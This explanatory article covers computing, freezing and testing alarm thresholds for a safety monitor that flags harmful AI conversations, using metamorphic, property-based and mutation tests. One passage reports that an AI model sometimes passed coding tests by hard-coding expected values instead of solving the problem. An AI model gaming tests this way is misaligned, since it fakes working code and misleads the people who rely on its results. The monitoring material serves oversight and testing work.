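A reviewer who read 100 of the alarms would find about 40 true ones in the case with more harm and 3 in the other. Software that tracks only the alarm rate would treat both cases the same, raising the threshold until the count returned to 1,055 a day. In the case with more harm, that threshold is 0.95, and the monitor raises 556 true alarms and 499 false ones. A chart of daily alarms would then be flat, although misses would have risen from 45 a day to 679, more than 120 of them because of the reset.

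The operator should instead recalculate the threshold from alarms that reviewers have confirmed as false. When harm rises, there are still about 1,000 of these false alarms a day, so the threshold stays at 0.90. The number rises to about 1,625 when harmless conversations score higher, which is a good reason to raise the threshold. Continuing to plot how many alarms the old threshold would have raised also makes a slow increase in harm easier to see.

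Software can help people decide when to read conversations. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests a method for detecting changes in the traffic that reaches four safety classifiers. The method detected 91.5% of the changes and raised a false alarm in 5.6% of control runs with no change. An alert doesn't show whether there is more harm or just different harmless traffic, so someone still has to read the conversations.

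### Looking for missed harm

If reviewers read n random conversations that raised no alarm and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of all such conversations are harmful. After 1,000 conversations, the limit is 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 missed harmful conversations a day on the invented service. Ruling out more than 100 a day would take about 30,000 conversations, or 1,000 hours of reading.

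Random review is therefore useful mainly for catching large failures. If a new disguise got 1,000 extra harmful conversations a day past the monitor, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one.

Reviewers who read conversations scoring just below the threshold will find more of the familiar kinds of harm, but they will miss harmful conversations whose disguise pushes their scores close to zero. They therefore need to sample the lower scores as well. Suppose they read 500 conversations a day from the 0.80 to 0.90 band and 500 from all those below 0.80. Each harmful conversation they find represents about 8 a day in the first group and about 2,000 a day in the second. One harmful conversation in the second group is too few for a reliable estimate, but it is a good reason to search for similar ones.

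Reviewers may also miss a disguise that the monitor missed. Still, an operator who has promised a minimum detection rate needs this kind of review more than one who has promised a ceiling.

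## Testing that a threshold is computed and not hard-coded

Recalculating a threshold after a model update helps only if the software uses the new data. A program can load fresh labels, draw a new ROC curve and still return a number that an engineer typed in a year earlier. The program won't crash, and the number may well have been right when it was entered. The statistical guarantees behind a ceiling on false alarms don't cover this error, because they hold only if the program follows the formula.

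### Four numbers that look alike

A hard-coded threshold is a number written into the software that stays the same when the curve or the target changes. If an engineer finds "0.90" in the invented monitor's software, the test is whether the software would keep using 0.90 regardless of the results on the labelled conversations. If it would, the threshold is hard-coded.

A threshold of 0.90 in a settings file may be hard-coded, or it may be frozen, meaning that the software computed it from recorded data and the operator holds it fixed until someone recomputes it. Freezing is often sensible, since a threshold that resets itself with the alarm rate can hide a rise in harm. To tell whether the threshold is hard-coded or frozen, the engineer has to rerun the calculation. If it is frozen, the recorded data should give 0.90 again, and data with a clearly different curve should give a different number.

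The engineer may also find "0.001", the 0.1% ceiling on false positives. It belongs in the settings because it is a target that a person has to choose. According to Wikimedia's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"*, some tools that used ORES, Wikimedia's service for scoring edits to Wikipedia, requested "the threshold that gives 90% recall". When the model behind the service changes, such a tool can keep the same request, and only the threshold it receives has to change.

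A cut-off can also be computed from how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad and the monitor gives calibrated probabilities, Elkan's rule puts the cut-off at 1/1,001. This cut-off should change with that ratio but not with the curve, so an engineer who tested it by changing the curve would wrongly conclude that it was hard-coded.

By default, classifiers in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, predict the positive class when its probability is above 0.5 or its decision score is above 0. The library's guide *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* describes these defaults as "hard-coded cut-off rules" that are not ideal for most uses. The library offers one tool that tunes the threshold on data and another that applies a number the user supplies. That number could be frozen or hard-coded, depending on how the user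 arrived at it.

A hard-coded threshold may no longer be valid when something around it changes, such as when the model trains on new data. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes machine learning systems as so entangled that "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Resetting dozens of thresholds by hand is slow and error-prone, so the usual remedy is to compute each one from held-out labelled data.

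### A selector in a few lines

The pseudocode below does this for a ceiling on false positives. The first function builds a labelled ROC curve, and the second chooses a threshold from it.

```
build_curve(scores, labels):
    curve = [ (threshold: infinity, fpr: 0, detection: 0) ]
    for each distinct value t in scores:
        fpr       = share of harmless items with score >= t
        detection = share of harmful items with score >= t
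        add (t, fpr, detection) to curve
    return curve

select_threshold(curve, ceiling):
    allowed = rows of curve with fpr <= ceiling
    best    = row of allowed with the lowest threshold
    if best.threshold is infinity:
        stop with "no usable threshold meets this ceiling"
    return best.threshold
```

Given the seven rows of the running example and a ceiling of 0.1%, the first function keeps the rows for infinity, 0.95 and 0.90, and returns 0.90. For a minimum detection rate, the second function would keep the rows that reach the minimum and return the highest threshold among them.

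Because conversations can have tied scores, the curve has one row for each distinct score rather than one for each conversation. Suppose eight harmless conversations score above 0.90 and six score exactly 0.90. A program that goes through them one at a time reaches its tenth false alarm partway through the tie and returns 0.90. In use, that threshold flags all six tied conversations, for a total of 14 false alarms.

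The live monitor must also treat a score exactly on the threshold as the selector does. If the invented monitor gave scores only in steps of 0.05, the 20 harmful conversations between 0.90 and 0.95 would all score exactly 0.90. With a threshold of 0.90, if the selector counted scores at or above the threshold but the live monitor raised alarms only above it, detection would be 45% instead of 55%. This mismatch can arise even within scikit-learn, where the rates in *roc_curve* count scores at or above each threshold but default predictions require a probability above 0.5.

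Row order does not affect this selector because it checks every row. A faster version might stop at the first row that breaks the ceiling. That works on a sorted curve, but if the row for 0.70 came first, the faster version would stop there and find nothing.

Sometimes no score on the list meets the target. If 11 harmless conversations share the highest possible score, every usable threshold gives a false-alarm rate above a ceiling of 0.1%, and only the row for infinity remains. Returning infinity would meet the ceiling, but the monitor would never raise an alarm, so the selector stops and reports the problem. Since version 1.3, scikit-learn has also used infinity for the point where nothing raises an alarm. It previously used a finite number that could exceed 1, as a developer pointed out in scikit-learn's *Thresholds can exceed 1 in roc_curve while providing probability estimate*. One workaround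 suggested there was to cap the number at 1, but then a conversation scoring exactly 1 would raise an alarm at a threshold that the curve lists as raising none.

Another scikit-learn default is harmless on a plot but can cost detection in a selector. Unless told otherwise, the function drops any point that lies on a straight line between its neighbours. Suppose a monitor with coarse scores produces these rows:

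| Threshold | False alarms (of 10,000) | Detections (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.98 | 7 | 50 |
| 0.97 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.96 | 13 | 70 |

The rows for 0.98 and 0.97 lie on the line between the other two, so the function leaves them out. A selector with a ceiling of 0.1% would then return 0.99 and detect 20% of the harmful conversations, when 0.97 would have detected 30%. Setting `drop_intermediate` to false keeps both rows.

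Rounding can also make a program allow one false alarm too few. With a ceiling of 0.29 and 100 items, the program should allow 29 false alarms. In ordinary computer arithmetic, however, 0.29 × 100 comes out slightly below 29, so a program that multiplies and then rounds down would allow only 28. Comparing rates, as the pseudocode does, is safer because 29 divided by 100 gives the same stored number as typing 0.29.

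### Why one correct answer proves little

Here is a much shorter selector:

```
select_threshold(curve, ceiling):
    return 0.90
```

A hard-coded threshold gives the correct answer on the running example with a ceiling of 0.1%, so a test suite that checked only this case would not detect the hard-coding.

Squaring every score exposes a hard-coded threshold. Scores between 0 and 1 keep their order when squared, so the ROC curve doesn't change, but the right threshold moves from 0.90 to 0.81. A threshold hard-coded at 0.90 now corresponds to about 0.949 on the original scale, so the monitor detects about 45% of harmful conversations instead of 55%. If we take square roots instead, the right threshold rises to about 0.949, and the hard-coded threshold corresponds to 0.81 on the original scale. The monitor then raises up to 50 false alarms on the labelled set, five times the permitted number.

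A programmer could hard-code 0.90 by accident, perhaps by pasting in a value while debugging. AI models can hard-code answers too. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) reports that the model sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected values instead of writing a general solution. Adding a few more fixed examples to the test would not help much, since a lookup table can hold several answers as easily as one.

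### Tests that change the input

Squaring the scores is an example of metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that has a predictable effect on the output. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey that credits the method to Chen and colleagues, illustrates it with *sin(x) = sin(π − x)*. A tester who doesn't know the sine of *x* can still check that a program gives the same answer for *x* and *π − x*.

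The method suits software whose correct output nobody knows in advance. In *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010) applied it to two classifiers in Weka, an open-source machine learning package. They generated random training sets and changed them in 11 ways, such as rescaling the values, reordering the columns or adding a column with no information. For one classifier, naive Bayes, some changes altered predictions that should have stayed the same.

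One cause was that Weka rounded each value to a multiple of the average gap between neighbouring values. Another was subtracting a tiny number from 1, which lost the tiny number. The same kind of loss could affect a monitor whose scores cluster near 1, like the one in Karne's study whose threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1.

In *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, Jung and Chang (2026) edit mathematics problems to test whether a language model's answer is reliable. A "must-hold" edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, while a "must-change" edit alters a condition that the answer depends on. A model that ignores the problem and repeats a memorised answer passes every must-hold check. In their experiments, the must-hold edit provided most of the reliability signal and the must-change edit added little. But the must-change edit is more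 useful for detecting a hard-coded threshold, because a constant passes any test that only requires the answer to stay the same.

The table applies both kinds of test to the invented monitor. Unless it says otherwise, the rule is a ceiling of 0.1%.

| Test | Correct result | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square or halve every score | The same conversations raise alarms; the threshold becomes 0.81 or 0.45 | Constants | A hard-coded rank, such as "flag the top 120" |
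| New random curve | The threshold meets the ceiling and the next lower score does not | Constants, memorised answers, hard-coded ranks | Ties and impossible targets, unless the generator produces them |
| Looser ceiling, 0.5% | The threshold does not rise; here it falls to 0.80 | Reversed comparisons | Constants, if the test only forbids a rise |
| Harm ten times rarer, or a new cost ratio | The ceiling rule stays at 0.90; the cost rule responds | A base rate taken from the labelled set; a cost setting with no effect | Constants under the ceiling rule |
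| Each harmless item repeated ten times | The ceiling rule stays at 0.90; the highest F1 moves from 0.80 to 0.90 | A hard-coded number of false alarms; F1 used by mistake | Constants under the ceiling rule |
| Shuffled rows | The threshold stays the same | Code that needs sorted input | Constants |
| Shuffled labels | The threshold rises well above 0.95 | Code that ignores the labels | Small errors in applying the ceiling |
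| Exhaustive search | Both methods agree | Any departure from the definition | Mistakes that both methods share |

A function that always returns 0.90 passes the tests for a looser ceiling, rarer harm, repeated items and shuffled rows if the looser-ceiling test only checks that the threshold doesn't rise. The function fails if that test requires the threshold to fall to 0.80.

Halving the scores is the safest way to rescale them, because binary computers normally halve a number without rounding. However, halving misses some faults. scikit-learn's *TunedThresholdClassifierCV* tries 100 thresholds by default. If a program spaced its candidate thresholds evenly between the lowest and highest scores, halving would not change its behavior, because the candidates would shrink with the scores.

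Raising every score to the 100th power would expose a search that only tries thresholds a hundredth apart. The correct threshold moves from 0.9 to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, but the search has no candidates between 0 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.01 corresponds to about 0.955 on the original scale, where the monitor detects less than 45% of harmful conversations. Two close scores can round to the same value after a power or root is applied, so the tester should check for new ties.

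For the same reason, the test should compare which conversations raise alarms, not only the thresholds. A correct selector might place the threshold halfway between two neighbouring scores. Squaring a midpoint does not give the midpoint of the squares, so the threshold computed from squared scores would differ slightly from the square of the original threshold, even though every conversation got the same verdict.

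Repeating the harmless items separates rules that use rates from rules that use counts. With ten copies of each, the invented monitor's false alarms at a threshold of 0.90 rise from 10 to 100, but the false alarm rate is still 0.1%. F1 uses counts, so it falls from 0.72 to 0.33 at a threshold of 0.80 but only from 0.69 to 0.54 at 0.90, which becomes the best threshold by F1.

The copies also change the binomial bound. The number of false alarms it allows rises from four to 83, which is enough for eight of the original false alarms with all their copies. The threshold therefore falls, although the operator has learned nothing new. The formula is correct, but it treats the copies as independent conversations. A log full of duplicated requests would cause the same problem, so the software should remove duplicates before counting.

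### When a correct program fails the test

Xie and colleagues distinguished changes that must not alter a correct program's answer from changes that are only expected not to. For example, one of their classifiers predicts the most common label among a case's nearest neighbours. If two labels tie, renaming them can change which one the program picks, and neither choice is an error.

The rule that minimises expected cost has similar ties. If a miss is exactly 625 times as bad as a false alarm, thresholds of 0.80 and 0.70 have the same daily cost on the invented service:

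30 × 625 + 5,000 = 22 × 625 + 10,000 = 23,750.

When two thresholds tie for the lowest cost, a correct program may return either one, and shuffling the rows may change which one it returns. The designer can require the program to return the higher threshold in a tie, or the test can accept any threshold with the lowest cost.

A small change in the cost ratio may also leave the best threshold unchanged. The best threshold in the table is 0.70 for any cost ratio from 625 to 3,333, so a test that passes only if the threshold changes when the ratio doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 would fail a correct program. Raising the ratio to 10,000 should move the threshold to 0.50. Making harm ten times rarer at a ratio of 1,000 should move it to 0.90.

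A sharper test is to make harm ten times rarer and each miss ten times worse at the same time. The critical slope barely changes, so the threshold should stay at 0.70. A program that uses only one of the two settings will give a different threshold. Making misses and false alarms worse by the same factor should also leave the threshold unchanged.

### Random curves and exhaustive search

Writing each changed input by hand is tedious, and programmers tend to think of the cases their program already handles. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a tool that generates the inputs instead. The programmer writes a Haskell function that expresses a property that should always hold, and the tool tests it on random inputs. This is now called property-based testing.

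To test the ceiling rule, it is enough to check that the false-positive rate is within the ceiling at the chosen threshold and exceeds it at the next lower score. Lowering the threshold never reduces the rate, so exactly one score on any curve meets both conditions, except in two cases. If the chosen threshold is the lowest score, there is no next lower score to check. If the program reports that no threshold works, the rate at the highest score must exceed the ceiling.

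A constant is unlikely to pass such tests. Even with a one-in-ten chance of giving the right verdicts on each random curve, it would pass ten curves in a row only about once in ten billion attempts. A lookup table does no better, because its author can't know which curves the tool will generate.

Random data can still miss the difficult cases. If a generator draws scores from a continuous range, two conversations will almost never tie, and if it draws ceilings the same way, a measured rate will almost never equal the ceiling exactly. Claessen and Hughes's tool lets users define custom generators and observe the distribution of the test data. A generator for a threshold selector should round some scores to one decimal place, set some ceilings equal to a possible rate such as 10 in 10,000, and produce some sets with more harmless items tied at the top score than the ceiling allows. It should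 also vary the sizes of the two classes.

An exhaustive search independently checks the threshold computed for every random curve. It tries each distinct score as the threshold, counts the false alarms from scratch, and keeps the lowest threshold that passes. On the invented labelled set this could take about 100 million comparisons, which is too slow for frequent use in some systems, but the search is fast enough on test sets of 50 items.

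The search is most informative if someone other than the selector's author wrote it, because an engineer who writes both may misread the target the same way in each. If that engineer thought a ceiling of 0.1% applied to all conversations, not only harmless ones, the two results would agree perfectly and both would be wrong. Scikit-learn has two functions that can be used in the search. Version 1.8 introduced *confusion_matrix_at_thresholds*, which returns the four outcome counts at every threshold, and *Version 1.9* (2026) added *metric_at_thresholds*, which computes any chosen measure at every threshold.

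### Testing the tests

Mutation testing checks whether a test suite would detect an error. The tester adds a small deliberate mistake to the program, creating a mutant, and runs the tests on it. If all the tests pass, the suite has a gap. The table lists six possible mistakes in the invented monitor's software.

| Deliberate mistake | Threshold on the running example | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
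| Require a rate below the ceiling, not equal to it | 0.95 | The running example |
| Ignore the supplied ceiling and always use 0.1% | 0.90 | A ceiling of 0.5% |
| Divide false alarms by all items, not only harmless ones | 0.90 | A set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items |
| Stop at the first row that breaks the ceiling | 0.90 | Shuffled rows |
| Raise live alarms only above the threshold | 0.90 | Tied scores sent through the live monitor |
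| Return 0.90 | 0.90 | Squared scores |

Five of the six give the right threshold on the running example. The third is easy to miss because harmful conversations are only 2% of the labelled set, so dividing by all 10,200 conversations instead of the 10,000 harmless ones barely changes the false alarm rate. On a set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, the same mistake would make a 1% ceiling allow 20 false alarms instead of 10.

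Xie and colleagues used a tool that automatically inserts coding mistakes, such as replacing one comparison sign with another, and report that their metamorphic tests exposed a very high share of the faulty versions. They also found that a classifier's usual accuracy figures can look normal when its code is wrong, so a plausible detection rate is not a good enough reason to accept a selector. *Measuring Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations for Image Processing Using Mutation Testing* describes an experiment in which Sim and colleagues inserted similar mistakes into an edge-detection program for images. Metamorphic tests caught up to 90% of the faulty versions.

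Some mutants survive even when the tests have no gap. For example, if a program sorts the rows and then searches all of them for the lowest permitted threshold, deleting the sort changes only the running time. A person has to read the surviving mutants and decide which ones matter.

### Where constants hide

An engineer can search the code for numeric literals (numbers written directly in the code) in minutes and without test data. The search would find `return 0.90`, but it also finds many legitimate numbers, so the engineer has to sort the results into targets, costs, thresholds and everything else.

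The search can miss a threshold that is stored in a settings file, a database or a spreadsheet, or one written as 9/10. The engineer should check default values especially carefully, because the software may load the recorded threshold but use 0.5 if it can't find one. A misspelled file name could then set the invented service's threshold to 0.50, causing 50,000 false alarms a day, even if the selector passed every test. The software should not start if the record is missing, and the engineer can test this by deleting the record.

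An old fixed threshold can also remain in a branch of the code that nobody expects to run. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, whose trading system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Deleting the old branch is better than testing that it stays inactive.

None of this shows that the live monitor uses the threshold that the selector computed. *Machine Learning Testing* mentions an evaluation on nine applications in which relations for individual functions were 170% more effective than relations for whole applications, so testing the selector by itself is worthwhile. But catching a mistake in how the threshold gets from the selector to the live monitor requires a test that covers both.

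To check that the live monitor applies the threshold correctly, the operator can send the labelled conversations through it and count the alarms. The monitor in the invented example should raise 110 true alarms and 10 false ones. If it raises 90 and 5, the alarm may require a score above the threshold rather than at or above it, or someone may have rounded the threshold when saving it. Rounding to six decimal places would not change a threshold of 0.90, but it would turn the threshold in Karne's study into exactly 1.

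The operator should then change the recorded threshold to 0.80 in a test copy of the system and repeat the run. The counts should become 140 and 50. If they don't change, the live monitor is getting its threshold from somewhere else.

In deployment, checking that the daily number of alarms stays within a wide range gives some further protection. The invented service normally has about 1,055 alarms a day, so a warning that triggers below 500 or above 3,000 would rarely go off by chance but would catch the fallback to 0.5 on its first day.

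### A record for each threshold

A frozen threshold is only as trustworthy as the operator's ability to recompute it. Sculley and colleagues object to software that passes important quantities around as bare numbers, and say that a parameter should carry the information that it is, for example, a decision threshold. A record stored with the threshold can do this:

| Item | Entry for the invented monitor |
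|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.90, stored at full precision; alarm at or above |
| Rule and target | Measured false-positive rate of at most 0.1%; who chose it, when and why |
| Data | Name and fingerprint of the calibration set; 10,000 harmless and 200 harmful conversations; source and dates |
| Versions | Monitor, watched model and selector code |
| Result | 10 false alarms and 110 detections |
| Recompute when | The monitor, the watched model or the target changes |

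The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the contents of a file, so it changes if anyone alters a single label. Fingerprints of individual conversations also let the software check that none of them appears in both the calibration set and the monitor's training data. The scikit-learn guide warns against using the same data to train a classifier and tune its threshold, and this check tests for that overlap.

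An auditor can use the record to fetch the code and data, rerun the calculation with the recorded target, and check whether the result is 0.90. An automated job can repeat this check every night and raise an alert if the deployed threshold has no record or if the versions in the record no longer match those in use. A developer running a thousand probes needs this automation to keep track of them.

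However, rerunning the calculation does not show whether the threshold is hard-coded. A selector that always returns 0.90 will reproduce a recorded threshold of 0.90, so the auditor also needs the results of the changed-input tests on the same version of the code.

Keeping the data may conflict with a promise to delete users' conversations. The operator can delete the text and keep the scores and labels, which are enough to rerun the selector, but would need a new calibration set after a model update.

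### A computed threshold can still be wrong

A selector can pass all these tests while optimising an unsuitable measure. By default, scikit-learn's tuning tool maximises balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless items that raise no alarm. The same threshold maximises Youden's index, so on the invented monitor the tool would choose 0.50 and produce 50,000 false alarms a day. That threshold would adjust correctly if someone squared the scores, and it would match the result of an exhaustive search. The library's guide recommends choosing a measure that suits the user's case, but no test can detect whether someone accepted the default without thinking about it.

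The tests also don't check where the data came from. They would give the same results if the 10,000 harmless conversations all came from one company's customers, or if reviewers had mislabelled ten of the harmful conversations. A passing result means that the software computed the right threshold from this curve and this target. The people named in the record have to judge whether 0.1% was a reasonable ceiling and whether the conversations resemble today's traffic.
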